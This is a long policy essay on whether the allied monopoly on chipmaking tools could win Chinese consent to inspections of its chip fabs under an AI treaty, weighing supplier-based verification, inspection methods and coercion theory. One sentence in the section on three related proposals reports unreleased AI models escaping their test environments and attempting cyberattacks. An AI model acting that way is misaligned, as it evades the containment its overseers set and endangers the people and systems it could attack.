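# Using the Allied Chipmaking-Tool Monopoly to Secure Inspections in China Before It Ends

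## How chipmaking tools, export controls and inspection fit together

Semiconductor manufacturing equipment turns discs of silicon into computer chips. Chip factories, or fabs, buy the most advanced machines from a handful of companies in the Netherlands, the United States and Japan, and some of their hardest-to-make parts come from Germany. China cannot yet make the most advanced chips in large numbers without this equipment. Since 2019, governments in the supplying countries have gradually limited what Chinese fabs may buy.

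Some AI policy specialists think the allied monopoly on chipmaking tools gives the suppliers' governments a bargaining advantage, but a temporary one, because Chinese engineers are working on replacements. They argue that these governments should use it now to get China to agree to inspections of its chip production. Critics answer that refusing to sell machines cannot make a country accept inspectors. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how a fab works and how much outsiders can learn about one with and without permission to enter.

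### From blank wafer to chip

Chipmakers build many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Finishing a wafer takes hundreds of steps on dozens of kinds of machines, called tools. Tools make up 70 to 80% of the $10 billion to $20 billion cost of a new chip factory, or fab, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a briefing from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

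Most of the steps belong to a cycle that the wafer repeats as the circuit is built up in layers. First, a deposition tool lays a thin film of material on the wafer. A machine called a coater/developer then coats the film with photoresist, a liquid that changes chemically where light strikes it. Next, a lithography scanner projects the pattern for that layer onto the resist, and the wafer returns to the coater/developer, which washes away the parts that the light has altered. The remaining resist works as a stencil, and an etching tool cuts through the gaps in it. Other tools strip and clean the surface, and measuring tools look for defects and check that the new layer is aligned with the one below. An error of a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) can ruin the chips.

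The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for scanners. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both from California, compete with Japan's Tokyo Electron in deposition and etching tools. Tokyo Electron also makes most of the world's coater/developers. KLA, also Californian, specialises in measurement and inspection tools.

Lithography, more than any other step, determines how fine a chip's pattern can be, and two kinds matter in this dispute. Immersion DUV lithography sends deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. EUV lithography, the newer kind, uses extreme ultraviolet light, whose wavelength of 13.5 nanometres is about a fourteenth as long. Glass absorbs this light, so EUV scanners steer it with mirrors made by the German optics firm Zeiss. They produce the light by vaporising tin droplets with a laser from Trumpf, another German firm. One EUV scanner can cost nearly $400 million.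 A fab without any can still make advanced chips on immersion tools by printing a single layer in several passes, but every extra pass adds cost and another chance of error.

### Who holds which step

Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* estimates that sales of wafer fab equipment were $129 billion in 2025 and will reach about $162 billion in 2026. ASML ranks first in TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, with revenue of $27.5 billion, and the rest of the top five are Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. These five companies hold perhaps 70 to 75% of the market, according to The Machine Behind AI's *Semiconductor Equipment*, an unsigned online primer. Chinese toolmakers' share of the market rose from 1.2% in 2021 to 6.5% in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite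 U.S. Sanctions* (2026).

These totals are a poor guide to which companies could stop a fab from working. A fab needs every step in the cycle, so a company with a small share of total sales can stop the whole production line if no one else makes its product.

By that test, ASML has a true monopoly in EUV scanners, since no other company sells them. Zeiss and Trumpf hold the same position as suppliers to ASML, which has no other source for its optics and lasers, respectively. Zeiss's capacity limits ASML's, according to a summary of ASML's annual report at longform.social. Tokyo Electron had a near-monopoly in coater/developers in 2024, with 92% of the market, and supplied all of the models that work alongside EUV scanners, the trade paper China Electronics News reported. Lasertec, a Japanese firm, comes close to a monopoly in machines that inspect EUV masks, the master patterns from which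 scanners print.

Etching and deposition look much more like ordinary markets. Castellano (2026), in *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025*, describes deposition as the largest and most diversified equipment market, and the share Applied Materials lost went to competitors. A Chinese fab that Applied Materials had to turn away could try Tokyo Electron, unless the Japanese government stopped that sale too. "Tool monopoly" is therefore a slightly loose phrase for allied firms' joint hold on tools and parts that have no adequate Chinese substitute. That hold is a set of monopolies and near-monopolies, some of which last only while several governments act together.

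### Counting chips and controlling tools

Negotiators working on AI have reason to care how many chips a fab makes, because chips are the only one of the three main ingredients of an AI system that inspectors can count. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that chips are physical objects in limited supply, while data and algorithms are easily copied. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors. A state that has promised not to run such training could support its promise by showing where its processors are and what they are doing, but the less complete the count, the weaker this evidence would be. The current count is far from complete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI for a world stock of 20.2 million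 frontier AI chips, of which hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, have no known owner. New chips are much easier to track, because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate them, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Counting would therefore start at the fab, and chips from an unknown fab would be missing from every later count.

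*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft of such a treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and tracks AI chips from the fab to declared data centres. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, as does Barnett, and Scher and Thiergart wrote their study there. The institute's researchers want governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at every mental task. A good part of the writing on how to verify chip production therefore comes from a small group that already thinks the danger justifies very intrusive measures.

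Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before shipping certain goods abroad. American controls can apply because of the item (such as an EUV scanner), the buyer (such as Huawei, the Chinese electronics company) or the use (chiefly making advanced AI chips or chipmaking tools). Under the foreign direct product rule, they can also cover some goods made abroad. For example, a Japanese firm may need an American licence for a tool it built in Japan if it used American machines, software or chips to build it. Japan and the Netherlands also have their own controls.

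These controls restrict supply, but they don't give the government imposing them the right to look inside a Chinese fab. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency in charge, already needs permission from the Chinese authorities to check what a buyer in China is doing, as IAPS notes.

### What the sellers of tools can see

Chip toolmakers stay in contact with their customers for years after a sale. The maker knows who ordered each machine and where it went, and its own engineers assemble and calibrate the most complex tools at the fab. It then provides spare parts, upgrades and repairs, and the rate at which a fab uses parts is a fair indication of how heavily it runs its machines. Toolmakers' service revenue rose 20% in the first half of 2025, partly because of upgrades and equipment-monitoring software, Industry Sourcing reported. Some of the contact is remote. PDF Solutions,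 which sells secure connections between fabs and their suppliers, describes more than 20 years of operation and thousands of tools on its network. This description comes from the company's advertising, but it does establish that a remote channel exists.

Supplier-based verification means tracking a country's chipmaking capacity through the sales, service and shipping records of the firms that make tools and parts. Even headline sales figures give some indication of where tools are going. China took 41% of the systems ASML sold in 2024 and 33% in 2025, by number of machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. A government with access to detailed records of buyers, addresses and service visits could learn much more about another country's capacity without sending inspectors.

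The number of scanners a country has limits how many chips it can make, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a scanner exposes 150 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year, and each wafer must pass under it 20 times. The scanner can then finish 52,500 wafers a year. If each wafer yields 30 working AI processors, that is enough for nearly 1.6 million processors. Real values differ from fab to fab, and some other tool may turn out to be the bottleneck, but overlooking even one scanner would still be a serious mistake.

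The method already has gaps. According to IAPS, Huawei has used sprawling networks of affiliated companies to obtain immersion scanners, so the buyer named on an order may not be the user. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that some older scanners in China get grey-market upgrades that the maker doesn't see. Toolmakers also have commercial reasons to keep their customers' affairs private, so a government would have to compel or persuade them to share what they know.

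Tracking chipmaking tools through sales and service records depends on the seller being foreign. When a Chinese fab installs a Chinese scanner with Chinese optics, nobody abroad has a record of the order or the servicing. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking critical items such as EUV machines could probably prevent covert chip production for years, unless other ways of producing chips become viable. Barnett likewise expects tracking to become substantially harder if the supply chain spreads out.

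Outsiders would probably lose their knowledge of China's chipmaking capacity gradually. A fab with Chinese etching tools and Dutch scanners still appears in ASML's records, and the number of scanners still limits its output, so outsiders would lose the most when China replaced foreign lithography. After that, they would have to rely on satellite images of construction sites, tracking of money and materials, and spies.

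### What inspectors would need to see

The alternative is territorial inspection, in which a state agrees to let inspectors check sites on its territory, whoever made the equipment there. This would still work after the sites had stopped using foreign tools, so it appeals to people who expect the foreign sellers to lose their knowledge of these sites.

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues would have an international technical body coordinate the monitoring of every plant that makes, or might be making, AI chips. Monitoring would run from the fabrication of processors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside them, through testing, packaging and assembly. A plant that the body could not track would have to stop producing AI chips. Scher and colleagues leave the exact monitoring methods to a future annex.

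The nearest thing to that annex is an older appendix by Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. It starts from three ways a state could make AI chips in secret: under-reporting a declared fab's output, hiding extra machines inside a declared fab, or building an undeclared fab. Most of the measures below address one of these. Writers on verification have paid more attention to secrets in data centres than to those in fabs, so some of the claims below about which secrets would be exposed are inferred from what each measure would record.

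Inspections depend on declarations, in which the state lists its fabs, the tools in them and their output. An enemy could use such a list to choose targets. Harack and colleagues describe the same problem with disclosing the locations of chips that armed forces depend on. In peacetime, foreign governments would also learn from a declaration how far China had got in developing its own tools.

Inspectors would then visit the fab and check its machines against the list. For a Chinese fab, this might be the most awkward measure. Nameplates and serial numbers show where a machine came from, so an accurate audit could document how the fab got around export controls and help the governments that impose them close the route. Baker would also have inspectors compare the building with its plans to find secret rooms. They would then see the layout, and a competitor can learn something about the process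 from the number and order of the tools.

To catch under-reporting, Baker suggests putting instruments on the tools or their power supply, and checking what the fab buys and everything that passes through its gates. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for gate monitoring. It let inspectors weigh vehicles leaving certain factories and sometimes X-ray them. But anyone who knows how many wafers went in and how many good chips came out can calculate the fab's yield (the share of chips that work), which manufacturers guard closely. Purchases of chemicals and gases also hint at the fab's manufacturing process.

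Scher and Thiergart add cameras and employee interviews to in-person visits. Cameras cover the time between visits and record how technicians run and repair the machines. Interviews can reveal things that no instrument would detect, and they also give foreigners the names of skilled engineers and some idea of what each one knows.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors also sample the chips themselves, possibly midway through production, to confirm that they contain whatever features the treaty requires. Sampling could expose the chip's design, so Scher and Thiergart would leave it to a few experts under strict security. A lighter check could use the identifier that many manufacturers put on each chip. Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, argues that an inspector could compare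 these identifiers with the manufacturer's records, if the manufacturer has kept them. Baker also considers examining the chipmaking machines directly, but warns that this may be harder and more disruptive and may raise stronger worries about secrecy.

Neutral inspectors might ease some of these fears. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends independent verification bodies and ways of sharing data that keep its contents private, but finds that no single technique gives enough protection against chip tampering.

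Undeclared fabs pose a different problem, because a state can show inspectors the fabs it has declared but can hardly show that it has no others. Harack and colleagues treat this asymmetry as basic to the whole subject. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because the plants are too large and complex to build unnoticed, and they expect this to hold in the coming years. To address the risk of covert fabs, Baker proposes satellites and other intelligence, short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, and monitoring of what toolmakers and material suppliers sell. Monitoring foreign suppliers is again supplier-based verification, but monitoring Chinese suppliers would require access to the toolmakers' factories as well as the fabs. The more completely China replaces foreign tools, the more sites inspectors need to enter, and the newest of those sites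 hold the technology China has worked hardest to acquire.

Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspection as highly feasible within a year. But they have low confidence in their ratings, all of which assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks. The rating is therefore a judgement about engineering and organisation, and it assumes the Chinese consent that the two sides of this dispute are arguing about.

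### Denial and conditional access

Few proposals combine fab inspections with export controls on chipmaking tools. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight plans for international AI agreements and found fab inspections in three, export controls on fab equipment in two, and both in none. Their sorting is a little strict, since Scher and Thiergart, whom they count only under inspections, say that controls on production equipment would make monitoring easier by reducing the number of countries involved. But making inspections easier is different from persuading a country to accept them, which depends a great deal on how the supplier withholds the tools.

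Denial means withholding chipmaking tools whatever the buyer does. The standard example is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners. In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block their sale to China, and the block has stayed in place. It set no conditions that a Chinese fab could meet to get one.

Conditional access means supplying or withholding tools according to whether the buyer meets a stated condition. No arrangement in force ties chip tools to inspections, but the draft treaty would. Under Article VI, countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial for AI chips and the tools that make them. Countries inside it, which have accepted monitoring, could normally expect approval for chips, but would have to apply for tools case by case. Approval for tools would depend on the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or leave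 the treaty. Scher and colleagues are stricter about tools because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a fab can produce chips for many, and they worry that a country could join, build up an industry and then withdraw. Barnett would apply a looser condition before any treaty exists, sending tools only to places likely to accept verification later.

Under the draft's condition, China could sign and open its fabs to inspectors, and the United States could still refuse it the scanners. Each transfer of tools would need the consensus of an executive council whose first two members are the United States and China.

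## The case for securing inspections while the monopoly lasts

The draft treaty would make monitoring a condition for buying chips and tools, but Scher and colleagues assume that China has already agreed to help lead the coalition. Using access to the tools to win that agreement is more ambitious.

No one seems to have published the full argument for securing inspections while the monopoly lasts. The version below combines claims that different authors have made for different purposes, and some of those authors would reject the conclusion.

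1. China needs allied chipmaking tools now to make advanced chips in large numbers.
2. This need will fade through substitution, as Chinese firms replace foreign tools and parts with their own.
3. A lasting treaty on AI must eventually rest on territorial inspection of chip production.
4. While China depends on allied tools, it will pay more for access to them, or to avoid tighter denial, than it will pay later.
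5. An inspection agreement that already works can outlast the dependence that helped to bring it about.

The allied governments should therefore use their hold on tools now, and inspections should be the price they ask.

As Chinese fabs switch to domestic tools, the allies have less to offer or threaten, and the fabs drop out of the sales and service records that let outsiders estimate their capacity. A government that waited until it needed inspectors would therefore have little left to trade for them.

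Only the first premise describes the present. The claims about substitution and the survival of agreements are forecasts, and the claim about what China will concede is a prediction of how its leaders would choose under pressure. These are all empirical questions, although nobody can answer some of them yet. The claim about inspection is partly empirical too, but how much certainty a treaty needs is a matter of judgement. The conclusion also rests on an unlisted assumption that inspections are the best use of the monopoly. Someone who would rather use it to protect an American lead, as Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic would, could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion.

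### What China needs, and why the need will fade

The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) credits allied controls with keeping EUV scanners out of China and holding Huawei's chip output to a fraction of what the American-led industry makes. But it also describes a gap in the controls. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and its main customer, Huawei, are still acquiring immersion DUV tools and finding new uses for them. SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips by exposing layers several times, according to the online magazine Tech Policy Press, and has reportedly made newer 5-nanometre chips, though with low yields and at high cost.

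China can make some advanced chips without EUV, so what it would give in exchange for better tools depends on how much they would increase its chip output and lower its cost per chip.

The allies could also use the two types of scanner differently in a negotiation. China has no supply of EUV scanners to lose, so the allies can only offer them. Chinese fabs do receive immersion scanners, along with parts and servicing, so the allies could threaten to cut them off. The American Enterprise Institute treats those sales as a mistake to correct. A negotiator might prefer to continue them for now and stop them only if China refused inspections, because once the allies had stopped the sales, they could offer to resume them but could no longer threaten to stop them.

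There is good evidence that China is trying to end its dependence and began well before the export controls. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, traces the effort back more than a decade, to when China's leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness. They have since spent tens of billions of dollars on the domestic industry while still buying the best foreign products they could get. If that account is right, the allies could not preserve China's dependence just by selling it more tools.

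Tech Policy Press calls chipmaking equipment perhaps the most genuine chokepoint in the technology contest, but adds that hopes of freezing China's capabilities have repeatedly proved too optimistic. China is funding several ways around the EUV monopoly, including nanoimprint lithography, which stamps a pattern into the resist instead of projecting it with light, and a long-shot attempt to build its own EUV machines. The monopoly's decline is much clearer than its pace. The case for acting now also needs a date for the monopoly's end, or at least some reason to think it will end before governments would have negotiated anyway.

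### Why a treaty would need inspectors in fabs

Plan A, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, gives the fullest picture of inspectors at work in Chinese fabs. It describes what would happen if the United States made only good decisions about AI while other countries behaved as they normally do. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. Auditors also work in chip factories, including SMIC's, to make sure that new chips go only to those data centres.

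Kokotajlo's team estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5% and used them to train the most dangerous AI it could, the team thinks China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate assumes the hidden stock stays small. A fab secretly adding new chips to it would shorten the time needed, so a treaty that starts with finding existing chips soon has to cover production too.

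Alexander says that establishing control over the chip supply is easy because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. This does mean there are few places to inspect, but Alexander assumes that China has already agreed to inspections.

A shorter or looser agreement might not need fab inspections. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead of waiting for futuristic verification technology. This could work while only a few organisations can train a leading model. Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, estimates in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) that perhaps two dozen can across both countries.

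Andrade also argues that time is short, but for reasons unrelated to lithography. Andrade thinks rules are possible now because the two governments can summon the heads of all the important laboratories by name. This will get harder as companies sell their services across more countries and release powerful models that anyone can run privately. One can therefore accept that time is short without agreeing that chipmaking tools are the right leverage.

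The word "eventually" therefore matters in the premise about inspection. Company audits might support a slowdown of a few years among known developers. But they would not reveal an unknown developer using uncounted chips, and that possibility would worry a treaty's members more the longer the treaty had to last.

### Whether China would pay the price

China would very likely give up more for allied tools now than after it has learned to make its own. The argument also requires that China value the tools enough to accept inspections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that access to the tools is worth 100 to China now and will be worth 30 in a few years, and that China counts admitting inspectors as a loss of 60. It would accept the trade now and refuse it later. If it counted the loss as 150, it would refuse both times, and the allies would gain nothing by hurrying.

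Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, comes close to the stronger claim in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). He writes that the first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing because the United States had no leverage. He says it now has some leverage through the inputs China needs to reach the frontier. In meetings in China, he heard Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists complain about export controls first and then ask to talk about managing risk.

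Those complaints suggest that the controls hurt China, but they don't show what it would concede to have them lifted. By the time of the Geneva talks, the Dutch government had been blocking EUV sales for about five years, so the United States and its allies already had considerable leverage over tools, but they gained nothing from it there.

Beall would not trade the controls for anything. Beall thinks they should keep tightening while the two governments cooperate on a narrow set of shared dangers, and wanted only a sentence acknowledging the risk and an official on each side with authority to work on it from the presidents' meeting in May 2026. If the pressure continues whether or not China cooperates, China cannot gain relief by cooperating. Beall's approach is to deny China access while holding talks, whereas conditional access would require a promise to stop tightening the controls if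 China cooperates.

Andrade's essay applies a more demanding test from the political scientist William Norris, who gives three conditions for economic pressure to work. The state applying it must need the trade less than its target does. The target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price. And the demand must be small enough for the target to accept, because no amount of economic pain will make a state give up an interest it regards as existential. Andrade thinks that American tariffs and export controls of the past decade met none of these conditions.

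Chipmaking tools are better leverage than tariffs in that China has no other seller to turn to, at least for EUV. The picture on mutual need is mixed, because China is a large customer of ASML and can retaliate by restricting rare earths, of which it controls roughly 70% of the world's supply. The main difficulty is how much the allies would be asking of China. Andrade writes that the controls themselves hardened Chinese officials' view that the country must not rely on anyone in a sector critical to its security, and inspectors would be asking to enter the factories built because of that view.

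In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a former State Department specialist in arms control with Russia favours talks and notes that China has long wanted them, but rates China's willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety as low.

In Plan A, China agrees because its leaders share some of the American worries about AI and are losing the race, so an enforced tie looks better to them than continuing it. The tool monopoly helps only indirectly, by keeping China behind. Nobody offers to sell China a scanner, and selling one too early might even weaken its reason to settle for a tie. Kokotajlo's team worked hard to make this agreement believable, according to Alexander, and still claims only that it is plausible.

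### Whether an agreement would last

Lock-in means that an inspection agreement survives after the bargaining power that helped obtain it is gone. None of these authors argues outright that this would happen, yet the whole case depends on it. If China would dismiss the inspectors as soon as it could make its own scanners, an early agreement would provide only a few years of inspections, and for most of that time the toolmakers' records would have been a reasonable substitute.

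Plan A may give China one reason to stay in the agreement however good its own tools become. Inspections run in both directions, so China would know where almost all of America's chips are and what they are being used for, and it would lose that knowledge if it threw the American auditors out. An agreement under which only China opened its fabs would not give it this reason to stay.

Alexander cites arms agreements that lasted for very different lengths of time. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine severely strained the last of them, which expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Alexander concludes that the United States and China should aim to get what they want from an AI agreement within a decade or two, before it falls apart. This makes lock-in more plausible, because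 the inspections would have to outlast the monopoly by only some years.

### Three proposals that come close

The most similar recent argument appeared in October 2026, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Unreleased models had been breaking out of the closed environments in which companies test them, and some had attempted cyberattacks. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

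A threat can help persuade a reluctant China because China will compare any deal with what happens if it refuses. The United States can therefore improve the deal, make refusal worse for China, or do both. Goldstein and Salib propose threatening to restrict trade unless China slows its AI development. The slowdown would be mutual, so China would also get American restraint.

This argument gets from a threat to an agreement in the same way as the argument about tools, but it differs in two respects. Its goal is a slowdown, and fab inspections would be at most a means to it. The leverage from trade also would not end when Chinese engineers perfect a scanner, so a government that could credibly threaten trade in general would have much less reason to rush. However, restricting trade hurts the country that does it, probably more than withholding a few specialised machines would.

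Any such threat must also come with what bargaining theorists call assurance, a believable promise that the pressure will stop, and not return, if the other side complies. Without that promise, China would have no reason to comply.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies more on the benefits of membership than on threats. Members get chips, security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and they accept monitoring, limits on training and restrictions on AI research. Countries outside the treaty could face sanctions, visa bans and eventually action to disrupt their AI projects if export controls are not enough.

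These incentives are aimed at countries other than the founders, China and the United States. Scher and colleagues expect those two to join because each comes to fear superintelligence and wants proof that the other has stopped. A coalition that includes both could then attract nearly every other country. To use the same incentives on China, the allies would have to treat it as an applicant, and China would presumably not apply to a club in which its main rival already had a veto over its chipmaking tools.

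Scher and colleagues think delay is dangerous, partly because bottlenecks in the supply chain become more likely to loosen. This worries them because a concentrated industry is easier to verify, whatever its effect on China's willingness to sign. They also accept that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI, which supporters of a bargain over tools seldom mention. They put that lead at around six months in late 2025, the time the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up if the United States paused alone.

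*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) is the oldest of the three proposals and the only one based on power over supply. Its name comes from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to a bargain that offered countries civilian nuclear technology under safeguards. O'Keefe wrote that the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain, and could therefore form a club and decide who else received the chain's products.

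Members would commit to regulating advanced AI at home to a common safety standard, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and using export controls and other means to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The benefits might include cheap access to AI models, reserved computing capacity or cash. Experts from an intergovernmental body would carry out inspections, and members would also assess one another. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and so lose access to advanced chips and software.

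These inspections would check whether governments were enforcing safety standards on AI developers. O'Keefe's plan did not particularly need inspectors in fabs, because club members ran nearly all the important ones. The sanction and the monitoring both depended on the allies' control of supply. China was trying to build an independent chip industry, and O'Keefe wrote that if it succeeded, Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted".

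O'Keefe left open whether China should join the club from the start. Under the closing-window argument, which relies on the same forecast, the club should admit China before China can do without it, on terms that include inspection. If the club waited longer, it would be negotiating with a country that had its own chips and perhaps its own club.

O'Keefe warns that a country could break the agreement and keep computing equipment and AI models that others had shared with it, and the draft treaty reflects a similar concern about what members might take when they leave. EUV scanners are the most valuable thing the allies could offer China in exchange for inspections, but they would also do the most for its chip production if it later expelled the inspectors. Threatening to withhold servicing avoids this problem because it gives China nothing extra to keep.

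### Starting now or losing the only chance

The argument has two versions, which imply very different policies. In the weak version, governments should begin talks now because verification takes a long time to work out and the allies' position is better today than it will be later. In the strong version, the allies can get inspectors into Chinese fabs only while the monopoly lasts.

Many people support something like the weak version, though few mention tools. In its 2026 recommendations, the think tank IFP called on the American government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for handling rapid advances. IFP describes the benefit as "option value", meaning that governments could cooperate later if they chose to. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to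 discuss a slower pace at their September talks. Nuclear inspection protocols took decades to evolve, as O'Keefe observes, which is another reason to start early.

The strong version of the argument must also claim that nothing else could later persuade China to admit inspectors, and the works closest to the argument count against that claim. Scher and colleagues rely on fear of superintelligence, and Plan A relies on fear and the appeal of a tie. Even Beall's Townhall article, which emphasizes leverage, calls mutual threat the foundation that holds when there is no trust. Any of these motives could survive the end of the monopoly, and a serious AI accident might strengthen them.

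The two versions would justify different actions. Preparing measures and holding talks carries little risk. Offering China EUV scanners, or threatening to stop servicing all its advanced fabs, would be a large gamble, and a government that did either because this was the last chance would need to be fairly sure of that. The evidence supports a claim between the two versions, that tools may add to China's reasons for agreeing to inspections but will add less each year.

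### The objection that no government is asking

Neither government has shown any interest in such a bargain. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that on 14 September 2026, ten days before American officials were due to meet Xi Jinping's delegation, President Trump said the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president. On the same day, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, then ruled out a moratorium, arguing that it would give China the advantage. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who saw the calls for a slowdown and the opposition to it as two forms of the same effort to contain China.

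Supporters can reply that they are recommending a policy, and that governments often come to want things they recently rejected. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and say the measures should therefore be ready for when leaders start looking for them. Alexander makes the same case for Plan A, using the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plan ready.

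Opinion inside the AI industry has also shifted quickly. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. By September the heads of both companies were urging the United States to coordinate a slowdown with China, according to ChinaTechNews.

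This is a good argument for starting work now. It supports using the monopoly less strongly, because bargaining power over tools, unlike a plan, will not last until a crisis comes. If leaders want inspections only after Chinese scanners work, they will have verification measures ready but much less to offer China in exchange for accepting them.

The allies may also have used their leverage for something else by then. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds describe American technology controls as standing between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, with a middle path more likely than either. A transactional government would at least be willing to bargain over its controls, but it could give them up for trade concessions as easily as for inspections, and it could only give them up once.

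## The case that denial cannot produce consent

A critic can agree that China needs allied tools now and will need them less each year, yet still expect a bargain over inspections to fail. The allies can withhold a scanner on their own, but to inspect a Chinese fab they need someone in China to open the gate, hand over the records and let foreigners question the engineers.

There are four reasons to doubt that withholding chipmaking tools will get China to consent to inspections. Denial gives China nothing to gain by complying. China would distrust any promise that the pressure would stop. States that expect further conflict avoid concessions that would weaken them in it. Inspectors also need their host's help every day, and a resentful host can give it badly. Most of the evidence comes from research on sanctions, military threats and nuclear weapons, and some of it applies better to chipmaking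 tools than the rest.

### Pressure that China cannot end

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966) that force alone does not make a threat effective. The victim must also know what will bring on the harm and what will prevent it, and must believe that complying will prevent it, because someone who expects to suffer either way has no reason to comply.

Political scientists divide coercion, the use of threats to change someone's behaviour, into deterrence, which aims to prevent an action, and compellence, which aims to bring one about. Pressuring China to admit inspectors would be compellence, which is usually harder. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) gives part of the reason. A deterrent threat changes nothing unless the target acts, but compellence often starts with the punishment already under way, so the coercer has to promise to stop it.

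Pauly's example of a threat with no way out dates from the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Asked what Iran should learn from the war, a senior American official answered, "Take a number." This may well have frightened Iran's leaders, but it gave them no idea how to avoid being next.

Denial of chipmaking tools has the same defect if the aim is inspections. In *The Impact of Sanctions*, a 2020 interview in Vital Interests, the political scientist Daniel Drezner distinguishes three kinds of sanctions: those a government will lift in return for a concession, those meant to stop a country from developing a technology at all, and those meant to weaken it over the long term. Governments often mix these purposes. But China cannot get the Dutch block on EUV scanners lifted by changing its behavior.

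Dario Amodei mixed these purposes in his proposals of September 2026. He called for restrictions that would slow China and widen the American lead over the next three to five years, but also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times collected hostile reactions, which the Russian outlet Sputnik republished as *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called the argument contradictory because Amodei wanted both China's cooperation and its containment.

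A government could widen its lead first and negotiate from it later, but the lead depends on keeping the restrictions in place. Anyone who values the restrictions for that reason will be reluctant to trade them away, and Chinese officials can work this out too.

Conditional access resolves this objection almost completely. If the allies said which tools, parts or services a fab would get once inspectors were working there, China would have a choice. The allies would give up some of what denial achieves. They would give up a lot by supplying EUV scanners and much less by continuing to service immersion scanners.

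### What access is worth

An offer of access also has to be valuable to China, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) suggests that governments overrate what they can offer. It argues that American policy wrongly assumes advanced chips are a permanent chokepoint. Smugglers reportedly bring chips to China through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Developers can improve models through better algorithms, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done. Much of the benefit of AI also depends on how quickly it spreads through an economy, and smaller models are often enough for that. Chatham House prefers several layers of control, including limits on training compute and checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud.

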